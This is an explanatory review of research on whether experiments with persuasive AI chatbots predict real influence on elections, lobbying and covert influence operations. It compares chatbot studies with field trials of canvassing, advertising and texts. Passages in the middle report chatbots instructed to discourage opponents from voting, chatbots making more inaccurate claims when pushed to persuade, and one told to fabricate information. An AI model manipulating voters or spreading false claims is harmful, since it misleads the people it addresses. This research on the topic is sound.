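# Do experiments on AI persuasion predict its effect in real campaigns, lobbying and elections?

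## How AI persuasion is tested, and what political influence involves

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. In politics, much of the recent research concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. In a typical experiment, a paid participant chats for about ten minutes about a government policy with a model instructed to argue for one side. The participant then rates the policy from 0 to 100. On average, people who had this conversation end up several points closer to the model's side than people who did not.

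It is unclear what this implies for an election, where nobody pays voters to listen, opponents respond, and polling day may be months away. Lobbying and covert propaganda differ even more from the experimental setting, because they often succeed or fail without any ordinary citizen changing their mind.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the same basic design as most work in the field. They recruited British adults through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, gave some demographic details and received one political issue at random. They then answered three questions about the issue on a 0–100 scale and explained their view in a text box.

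Next, a computer randomly assigned participants to talk with a persuasive model or to join a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The conversations ran from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants could leave after the second turn and still receive their fixed fee. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

The lottery is what lets researchers speak of cause and effect. With thousands of participants, the two groups will be nearly alike in age, party, stubbornness and everything else that nobody measured, so a clear gap between their later opinions must come from the conversation. That gap is the treatment effect:

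treatment effect = average opinion afterwards in the conversation group − average opinion afterwards in the control group

People's answers drift when they face the same question twice, and some participants guess what the researchers hope to see, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control group to show how much change to expect without persuasion. The control group's design also matters. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave their control group an AI conversation about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, which removes any effect of merely chatting with a machine. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed theirs an unrelated video. Researchers also adjust statistically for the opinions people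 gave at the start, which makes the estimate more precise.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay to the end. If everyone annoyed by the chatbot quit before the last question, those who remained would look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the two experiments on political actions, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants left after assignment, at similar rates across the versions of the treatment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found uneven dropout in two of their four studies. AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed above zero when they recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people.

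Most of these teams also preregister their studies, which means they file a dated statement of their hypotheses, intended sample and planned analyses before collecting data. A large experiment has dozens of outcomes and subgroups, and a few will look impressive by chance, so readers need to know which ones the researchers chose in advance. The work on political actions is a good example. In the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the average effects on six outcomes. They also explored whether the chatbot versions that changed opinions most also produced the most action, and found no sign that they did. Because that analysis was exploratory, they preregistered it for a second study with new participants and got the same result. Preregistration guards against selective reporting, but it doesn't make an artificial setting more realistic.

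All of these are survey experiments, in which people agree to take part in a study and the persuasion happens inside it. A field experiment randomises in the real setting, among people who were not recruited as participants. For example, a party might randomly choose which households its canvassers visit, then use public records to compare turnout between the chosen households and the rest. Many of the chosen households will never open the door, but they are still counted in the result.

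Both kinds of experiment can establish cause, but they differ in external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, describe this as a common problem in research on campaign effects: controlled exposure gives sound estimates for the people and conditions studied, but these may not apply to how people encounter political messages in everyday life. Some researchers therefore apply a lab-to-field discount, a guess at the fraction of an experimental effect that would remain in real use.

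### What a percentage point measures

The results usually come in percentage points, which are easy to misread as the share of people who changed sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 voters rate a policy from 0 to 100 and that conversations with a chatbot raise the average rating by 4 points. If every voter moved from 30 to 34, all 100 still oppose the policy, though a little less firmly. If 20 voters moved from 40 to 60 and the other 80 didn't move, the average also rose by 4, but 20 people went from opposing the policy to supporting it. Four voters could account for the whole rise only if each went from 0 to 100.

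So a 4-point average shift could occur with many people switching sides or with none, and it does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides. Even people who change sides on a policy may not change their vote, because they also weigh other issues and their feelings about the candidates, and some do not vote.

The same abbreviation, "pp", also covers other quantities. Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 19.7 points on petition signing, meaning that about 20 more people in every 100 signed after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. In the fundraising study that Hackenburg and colleagues ran with professional canvassers, one point meant one extra penny per person out of a £1 bonus. That team also found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI. This figure covers only opponents and includes any who would have switched anyway,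 so it is neither the average shift nor a treatment effect.

Chen and colleagues reported results in both forms. In their first study, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that US state colleges charge residents. It moved an index of three related questions by 0.363 on a five-point scale, or about 9% of the scale's range. The share of people agreeing with the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points.

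Comparisons between AI and older methods can go wrong when their effects are measured differently. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice and reports that chatbots moved support for US presidential candidates by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The first figure is a change in votes and the second is a change in ratings, so dividing one by the other does not show how many times stronger the chatbot is.

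### What campaigns, lobbyists and covert operators want

Election campaigns use persuasion to change the minds of people who are undecided or opposed, and mobilisation to get existing supporters to vote, donate or volunteer. In a race between two candidates, a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one. In countries where two parties dominate and most voters have settled loyalties, advertising may do more to bring out supporters than to convert opponents. Persuasion takes priority where several parties compete and voters move between them more freely.

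A chatbot that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support a petition, and gained signatures mostly from people who already did. An experiment that measures only opinions can therefore miss much of what a campaign would want from a chatbot.

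Lobbying is an attempt to influence decisions by legislators, ministers, regulators or their staff, usually on a particular bill, rule or contract. Direct lobbying consists of meetings, briefing papers and draft amendments. The audience may be a few dozen people who know the subject, have advisers, hear regularly from the other side and expect to deal with the same lobbyist again next year. They are very different from a member of an online panel who is encountering an argument for the first time.

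Lobbyists also work indirectly, by showing officials that the public cares about an issue. They organise petitions, letters and telephone calls, and some fake public support, a practice known as astroturfing. They need to change officials' beliefs about public opinion, which they can do without changing public opinion itself. The petition experiments are partly relevant because they used real petitions from pressure groups, such as Refugee Action's call to let asylum seekers work. However, they measured only whether people signed, not whether ministers took notice.

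An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift public opinion or political outcomes, often through false identities. The operator may be a foreign government, a domestic party or a firm working for either. It may aim to change people's minds, make a fringe position look popular, inflame an existing quarrel, or discourage a rival's supporters from voting. According to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

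### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues analyse chatbots using a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A person must receive a message, meaning that it reaches them and they attend to it, before they can accept or reject it. Survey experiments measure whether people accept a message, and they nearly guarantee that people receive it, because participants are paid (about £12 an hour in the work on political actions) and the software may stop them from skipping ahead. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants could not move on until they had spent at least 30 seconds on the page with the chatbot or video.

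The average effect on a whole electorate is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the effect on those who do. In another invented example, a chatbot that moves its users by 5 points but reaches 1% of voters shifts the electorate by an average of 0.05 points. An advertisement that moves viewers by only 0.2 points but reaches half the electorate shifts it by 0.1 points, twice as much. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers studying digital content in general have concentrated on the effect per person and neglected the number of people exposed. The multiplication also assumes that people who choose to talk to a political chatbot respond as paid participants do, but they may be keener on politics or already on the chatbot's side. How many people would choose to talk to one has to be measured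 separately.

Attention is the most obvious gap between experiment and practice, and there are at least five more.

- The comparator. A campaign deciding whether to use AI needs to know how it performs against the alternatives it could buy. Chen and colleagues compared their chatbots with a three-minute video in one study and with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds in the other, while Hackenburg and colleagues used crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers. "More persuasive than humans" means something different in each case.
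- Competition. Participants usually hear one side. Real political settings, as Vargiu and Nai point out, are full of opposing messages, and people can ignore any of them. If both parties use equally good chatbots, some of the effects may cancel out.
- The outcome. Most studies record an opinion. A campaign wants votes, and a lobbyist wants an amendment.
- Duration. The main measurement normally comes minutes after the conversation. A few teams have gone back later, Chen and colleagues after five weeks and Hackenburg and colleagues after as long as ten months.
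- The audience. Panel members have volunteered to answer questions. People who avoid politics, or who would never agree to such a conversation, may respond differently, and so may officials.

These gaps distort the results in different directions. Experiments pay participants for their attention and include no opponent, which probably makes the measured effects larger than real ones. But one ten-minute chat is little exposure compared with months of everyday chatbot use, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. A study that measures only opinions may also understate AI's effect on people who already agree but have not yet acted.

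People who study the question weigh these gaps differently and hold three broad views. Some think the experiments predict real influence, because the effects are large and have appeared across many models and issues, so a meaningful part of them should persist outside the survey. Others think the experiments overstate it, because few people will spend ten minutes with a political chatbot unless someone pays them, and because rivals will respond. A third group thinks the experiments miss the main routes of influence, which go through officials, manufactured public pressure and covert networks of false accounts.

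## The case that the experiments predict real influence

The view that the experiments predict real influence rests mainly on two papers published on the same day in December 2025. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in *Nature*, reported tests of chatbots that argued for real candidates during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues published their large British experiments on policy issues. David Rand, a Cornell professor of information science, was a senior author of both papers, and Hause Lin, who led the *Nature* study, also worked on the *Science* one. The other senior author of the *Science* paper was Christopher Summerfield of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

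These researchers expect chatbots to matter in elections, but they state the claim conditionally. In their exchange with the paper's reviewers, which *Nature* published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and co-authors wrote that such models, if deployed at large scale, "could have a meaningful influence on election outcomes". Rand was blunter in the New York Times article *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025), saying, "This is where there's going to be the frontier of innovation for political campaigning."

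Put step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Chatbots change opinions about real candidates during live campaigns, and they do so in several countries.
2. A conversation persuades people more than a written message does.
3. Campaigns can now buy conversation cheaply, because software does the talking.
4. Campaigns that buy it will therefore shift opinion by a sizeable amount.

The two papers directly test how AI persuasion affects opinions about candidates and whether conversation persuades people more than text does. They don't measure what a campaign would have to spend or how many voters it would reach.

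### Chatbots that argued for real candidates

The American experiment took place in late August and early September 2024, about two months before the presidential election, with 2,306 adults. Participants rated their preference from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, and said how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were that day. They then wrote a few sentences about the policy or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump.

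The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and fact-based and to address the participant's concerns. It received the participant's ratings and comments and could search the web. The chatbot and the participant exchanged three rounds of messages, which took roughly six minutes according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Participants wrote little, about 32 words in the first message.

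Before the chat, the researchers told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. According to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which seems to conflict with that introduction. Whether they knew matters for real campaigns, because a voter who opens a chat with a party's chatbot will probably know which side it is on.

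The experiment had no neutral control group, so Lin and colleagues compared the two groups with each other. The groups' average preferences ended up 2.9 points apart (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). This gap combines the effects of two chatbots that moved participants in opposite directions. If the two effects were equal, each chatbot moved its participants by about 1.4 points.

The better-known figure of 3.9 points covers only likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. They had more room to move towards Harris than her own supporters, many of whom started at or near the end of the scale. The figure is also a simple before-and-after change.

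In 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before the Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the Polish presidential election. The gaps between opposing chatbots were more than three times as large as in the United States. In the week before the November 2024 election, a smaller experiment in Massachusetts tested a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views on the measure, the gap was over 22 points.

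| Experiment | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots, 0–100 scale | Gap in stated vote, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 1,530 (766 with the standard chatbot) | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 (523 with the standard chatbot) | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |
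| Massachusetts ballot measure | 193 without strong views, of 501 | 22.7 | not applicable |

The Massachusetts experiment included a control chatbot for people with strong views. Compared with that control, the chatbot arguing for legalisation raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and the chatbot arguing against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. The sample included only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

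Many people also changed their stated vote. Myers and Rosenbluth report that about 1 in 10 voters in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the United States, moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. Futurism's *Based Voters* splits the American figure into 1 in 21 for the Harris chatbot and 1 in 35 for the Trump one. Lin and colleagues told the reviewers that the change of roughly 10 points in Canada and Poland was among people who had not backed the candidate at the start. Across all participants, support rose less, by about 2 percentage points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5 for Carney and 7 for Poilievre.

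The results on turnout were weaker. In the American experiment, the researchers also told the chatbots to encourage their own side to vote and discourage the other side. Supporters' self-rated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points, while attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect. The team dropped that instruction in Canada, where the chatbots did not detectably raise the intention to vote among supporters overall. Most participants in these studies had already said they were certain or nearly certain to vote, which left little room for an increase.

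### What the reviewers doubted

The manuscript that *Nature* first sent to reviewers contained only the two American experiments. One anonymous reviewer thought that people who agree to chat with an AI for a survey might be unusually open to its arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. The same reviewer called it a possible "overreach" to infer meaningful influence on an election from 2 or 3 points on a scale. Others asked whether the results depended on the particular models, the researchers' carefully written instructions, or participants' familiarity with chatbots. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who later wrote the commentary in *Nature*, were among the reviewers and signed their reports.

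Lin and colleagues answered several of these doubts by running the Canadian and Polish experiments. They chose countries that had important elections coming up and that members of the team knew well. In Canada they randomly varied whether participants talked with a GPT, DeepSeek or Llama model, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. In Poland, a chatbot instructed only to win support for its candidate, with no advice on how to persuade, did about as well as the standard version. Regular chatbot users were not consistently easier to persuade. The effects were larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among people more involved in politics, but they remained significant among participants with little trust in AI and among the politically involved.

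This makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to one model, country or set of instructions. But the new experiments do not answer the objection about willingness to talk, since they too recruited people who had agreed to take part in a study. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* acknowledges this and adds that getting voters to engage, especially the opposition supporters who responded most, would be "a major challenge", and that people who choose to join studies involving AI may be persuaded more than others.

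They also acknowledged that they had not measured behaviour. They had explained the experiment to participants before polling day to avoid influencing the real election, so they could study only what people said they would do. Rand's figure of one in ten also comes from asking people how they would vote "if the election were held that day", as he told AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025).

The difference between countries is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues suggest that new facts had less effect on Americans because they had already heard a lot about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris. They also mention the two-party contest and the chatbot's mixed message, since it tried both to win over opponents and to discourage them from voting. If prior knowledge is the main reason, the experiments support a narrower prediction than the one in the headlines. Chatbots would have their largest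 effects on ballot measures, and perhaps in contests between little-known candidates, and their smallest in a presidential race that voters have followed for a year.

### Four times as persuasive as advertising

Many news reports repeated the claim that the chatbot was about four times as persuasive as television advertising. According to Bailey and Torres, that figure comes from comparing the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters with the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The average advertisement must therefore have moved people by about one point.

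The American experiment didn't show participants any advertisements, so the comparison combines results from separate studies. It also uses the group whose views shifted most. Across all participants, each chatbot's average effect was 1.4 points, which is much closer to the advertising figure. Lin and colleagues wrote during peer review that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the presidential race. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand said the American shift was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

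The ratio also varies by subject. A magazine article reprinted by Brewminate reports that the chatbot shifted opinion by roughly 10 to 14 points in Massachusetts, while professional video advertisements on policy issues usually shift it by about 4.5 points. By those figures, the chatbot was two to three times as persuasive as the advertisements. The "four times" figure is best treated as a result for one group of American voters in one election.

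Even so, the comparison supports the view that chatbots could outdo advertising. The advertising figures also come from experiments, in which participants saw the advertisement because a researcher showed it to them. Attention arranged by researchers probably inflates both effects, so it would be unfair to discount only the chatbot's. The size of the discount could still differ a great deal, since people have to be willing to type replies to a chatbot but only have to keep looking at an advertisement.

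### Why conversation works

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI persuades people more through conversation than through a one-way message. Some of their 76,977 participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model, and others talked with the same model. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.6 points with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, relative increases of 41% and 52%. The team concluded that campaigns and other persuaders may come to prefer chatbots to one-way messages.

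*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that messages which drew Americans into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast their own result with those of recent smaller studies, and a very large sample like theirs can detect differences that a smaller one would miss. Their evidence is stronger for British policy issues, but they compared chatbot conversations with text written by the same AI models, so it does not show how a chatbot compares with the best leaflet or video a campaign could make.

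The British experiments were large enough to show which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. The team compared 19 models on 707 issues and randomly varied the models' instructions and the information they had about each participant.

Model size had a moderate effect. A model's persuasive effect rose by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. But among models that commercial developers had finished training in their own ways, the team found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, though they are thought to be the same size. Further training, including retraining aimed at persuasion, can therefore matter more than size.

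Personalisation contributed little. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on data that included people's age, gender and politics, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. In the Polish experiment, instructing the model not to tailor its arguments made no significant difference, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss of persuasive effect. A campaign may be able to get most of the effect without a detailed file on each voter.

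Information had a much larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. Instructions to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points. Two techniques with a good reputation among human persuaders did worse than the simplest instruction: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal experiences.

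The team also counted the fact-checkable claims the model made in each conversation. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per additional claim. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so the link between claims and persuasion is weaker evidence of causation than the comparison between instructions.

Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between opposing chatbots fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. One reviewer objected that this instruction also forbade critical thinking and rational argument, and so removed much more than facts. The examples the team then supplied partly support the objection. One chatbot compared Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener. The drop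 shows that the chatbots depended on substantive argument, but not how much the facts themselves contributed.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Lin and colleagues used Perplexity, an AI search service, to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements, and checked its ratings against those of a politically balanced group of people. Most statements were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though all the chatbots were instructed to stick to facts. The team also compared opening statements from 12 models and found that arguments for Trump were less accurate than arguments for Harris. Vargiu and Nai suggest that an imbalance in the models' knowledge may be the cause.

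Some of the ratings involve political judgement. When a chatbot cited economic growth as evidence of Trump's competence, Perplexity rated the claim inaccurate because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. A Trump supporter might call that a matter of interpretation. The human check makes the overall pattern more credible, but some individual ratings are still open to dispute.

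In the British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate on average. Accuracy fell when the models were told to use facts and evidence. Under those instructions, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

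False claims do not seem to make these chatbots persuasive. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more effective. Rand told Scientific American that inaccuracies arise because a model pushed to produce more and more claims runs out of good evidence and begins "grasping at straws".

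This trade-off weakens the prediction somewhat. In a campaign, opponents and journalists could publicise a chatbot's errors, and the publicity might lose the candidate more support than the conversations gained.

### From the experiments to a campaign

The claim that campaigns can now converse with voters cheaply is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from outside the two papers. In later work, which found AI more persuasive than champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that volunteers use messaging platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. Campaigns in India and Brazil use WhatsApp heavily. So the channels exist, and the main limit has been the number of people available to write replies, which software largely removes. The Polish result also supports the claim, because a chatbot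 with no special instructions performed about as well as one with a carefully written prompt.

Besides generating the text, however, a campaign has to find voters who will answer, and neither paper measured what that costs.

Supporters of this view can argue that the effect would matter even if most of it disappeared outside a survey. If three quarters of it did, the 10-point gaps in Canada and Poland would still be 2.5 points, and close elections are decided by smaller margins. The effect on the result would depend on how many voters talked with the AI.

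In a hypothetical race, a candidate trails by 10,000 votes and has a chatbot that wins over two in every 100 people it talks to, close to the change in stated vote for Harris. If all of those people would otherwise have voted for the leader, each one narrows the margin by two votes, so the campaign needs 250,000 conversations to draw level. At five in every 100, the figure for Carney, it needs 100,000. Both totals triple if only a third of the effect lasts until polling day, which is about what remained when Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again a month or more later. The totals rise further if the opponent also runs a chatbot.

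A national campaign that already sends millions of messages could conceivably reach totals like these, provided enough people reply and keep talking. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were free to leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which is encouraging. But the team calls voluntary engagement a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion outside the survey.

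## The case that the experiments overstate real influence

Many political scientists who study campaigns expect chatbots to have much less influence in real campaigns than in experiments. One reason is that voters may ignore a campaign's chatbot. But their best evidence comes from voters whom campaigns did reach. In American general elections, people who talked with a canvasser in the two months before election day voted almost exactly like people who hadn't.

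### Campaign contact and votes

That finding comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). The paper combines 40 earlier studies of letters, phone calls, canvassing and advertisements, most of them randomised, and adds nine new ones. In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one extra vote for every 800 people contacted, or one for every 175 on the most optimistic reading.

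Wherever the data allowed, Kalla and Broockman calculated the effect among people the campaign had reached, so unopened doors don't explain their result. Their own studies, with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016, did this by design. The organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey on many subjects, so that few would connect it with a later visit. In most of the studies, canvassers then gave people who answered the door either a persuasive message or a placebo, chosen at random, and the researchers compared only those people. Like the chatbot experiments, this comparison measured whether a message persuaded people who had received it.

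The canvassers' conversations also resembled those with Lin and colleagues' chatbots. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then described the candidates' records on that issue. The chatbots also started from what the participant cared about. Kalla and Broockman combined their own results with earlier ones and estimated that personal contact close to a general election raised support by 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

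If the opposing chatbots in the American experiment were equally effective, each changed stated support for Harris by about 1.6 points and for Trump by about 1.1. Both figures lie inside the interval for canvassing, so the field record can't rule out an effect of that size in a real American election, though it makes a smaller one more likely. The Canadian and Polish effects, at three to five points per chatbot, lie well outside the interval, but the field record covers only American elections.

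Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters have little left to learn by the end of a general election. They have already heard the arguments they care to remember in the news, and most learn what they want to know from the party label. Few people now hold views that might lead them to vote against their own party. Most survey experiments also measure opinions on policy issues, which seem to respond to persuasion differently from choices between candidates, so the large effects on policy opinions in the British experiments may be poor predictors of effects on votes.

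The explanation implies that persuasion should work better where party labels don't help voters choose. In ballot measure campaigns, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, where voters choose between candidates of the same party, it was 4.5 points, but with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. Lin and colleagues' American results fit this pattern.

Timing also mattered. Four of the studies measured persuasion both early in a general election campaign and nearer to polling day.

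| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once (points) | Early contact, measured later (points) | Contact near the election (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, letters | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Rick Perry for governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate 2016, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| State legislature special election, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The Ohio canvass ran from 27 August to 9 September, about the same time of year as Lin and colleagues' American experiment eight years later. It affected the Senate race at first, but had no detectable effect on the presidential race, even immediately. A chatbot tested in early September could therefore look effective when its effect is measured within minutes, yet change few votes in November.

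The popular explanation that campaigns have weak effects because the two sides cancel each other out doesn't fit these experiments. An opponent who doesn't know which voters the researchers chose for contact can't target a response at them alone, so if contact worked, those voters would still differ from the others.

One exception was Working America, which used early experiments to find the voters who responded to its message, then concentrated on them. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting. The comparison was not randomised, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the few positive late results could be flukes. If the method works, chatbots would suit it well because they can randomise their messages and record every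 reply.

The record also contains few studies of television and online advertising. Most of the trials tested a single contact, so many tiny effects could still add up over a whole campaign.

### Advertisements and text messages

Political advertisements can have little effect even on people who watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports an experiment repeated in 29 separate weeks between March and election day of the 2016 presidential race. It tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 members of an online survey panel, showing some people real campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement. More than nine in ten people who saw a campaign advertisement remembered it minutes later.

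Across 59 comparisons, an advertisement improved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about 1% of the scale's range. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack and positive ads.

The advertisements' effects were also similar early and late in the race. If voters stop responding as an election approaches, as Kalla and Broockman argue, the advertisements should have lost their effect by November. But in one of four statistical models, the effect on voting intentions did decline over time, so the evidence is unclear.

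Campaigns' own tests show slightly larger effects. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, obtained every experiment that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements in surveys. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents, and because the set was complete, nobody could have left out disappointing results. The average advertisement changed respondents' stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 in the presidential race.

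Hewitt and colleagues expect these effects to be "much smaller in the field". One of them, Ben Tappin, also helped lead the British chatbot experiments, so people who measure large effects in surveys may still expect far smaller ones outside them.

It is hard to say how steep the drop is. Kalla and Broockman's estimate for letters, television and online advertisements close to a general election is 0.28 points, about a third of Swayable's presidential figure. But the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.83, which includes both a complete loss of the effect and almost no loss. Hewitt and colleagues also cite research in which television's small effects per person add up over many advertisements and matter in close races.

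People also scroll past online advertisements in real feeds. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice*, randomly chose the Florida ZIP codes where a Democratic-leaning group would advertise on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 midterm elections. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times but watched them to the end only about a tenth as often. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote was very small.

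A campaign might use text messages to start conversations between voters and a chatbot. Katherine Haenschen and colleagues ran a randomised trial of texts with Vote.org, a non-profit that encourages voting, among roughly 7.1 million people before the same midterms. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, the texts raised turnout, measured with official voting records, by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people. Messages that only told people to vote early changed when people voted but did not affect turnout.

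At that rate, the hypothetical candidate who trails by 10,000 votes would need to text 4 million supporters to close the gap. The trial tested reminders rather than arguments or two-way exchanges, so it provides little evidence about what a chatbot could do once somebody replied.

### The Houston trial

Comparing surveys from one election with field trials from another is inexact because the messages and voters differ. A series of studies on trust in American elections allows a closer comparison. Many states began public information campaigns after the 2020 presidential election, and researchers tested the same kind of message first in surveys and then in a real campaign.

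In November 2022, Kousser, Gaudette and colleagues surveyed 3,038 eligible voters nationwide and 5,300 more in Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Los Angeles County for *Can informational videos increase trust in elections* (2024). They randomly assigned people to watch videos about how officials protect and count ballots. Not every video worked, but overall the videos could raise trust among Republicans, Democrats and independents. *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization*, a paper on survey experiments from the same period, argued that testing officials' real videos on their intended audiences gave the findings external validity.

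Scientific American describes another test of explanations of election security. Belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 10.6% among people who received only simple explanations, and 12.3% among people who also received a warning.

In 2024 the researchers tested similar messages where they had to compete for attention. They used a machine learning model to identify about 148,000 voters in the Houston area who were conservative and likely to distrust election officials, and randomly assigned roughly half of them to a campaign that ran from late September until the last days before the presidential election. The campaign used online videos, text messages, cable television spots, display advertisements and postcards to explain how officials enforce the laws that protect Texas elections.

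Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* summarises Kousser and colleagues' analysis of the results. They had turnout data for everyone and a survey of about 6,400 of the voters a month after the campaign began. The messages did not raise turnout or general confidence in elections, or make voters think illegal voting by non-citizens was less common. Trust in voting by mail may have risen slightly.

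Several things could have caused the difference. Voters could delete the texts and throw away the postcards, whereas survey participants had a video in front of them. The Houston campaign also targeted the people most likely to resist, while the 2022 surveys covered voters of every kind. Finally, the campaign took place during a presidential race, and the surveys came after a midterm election.

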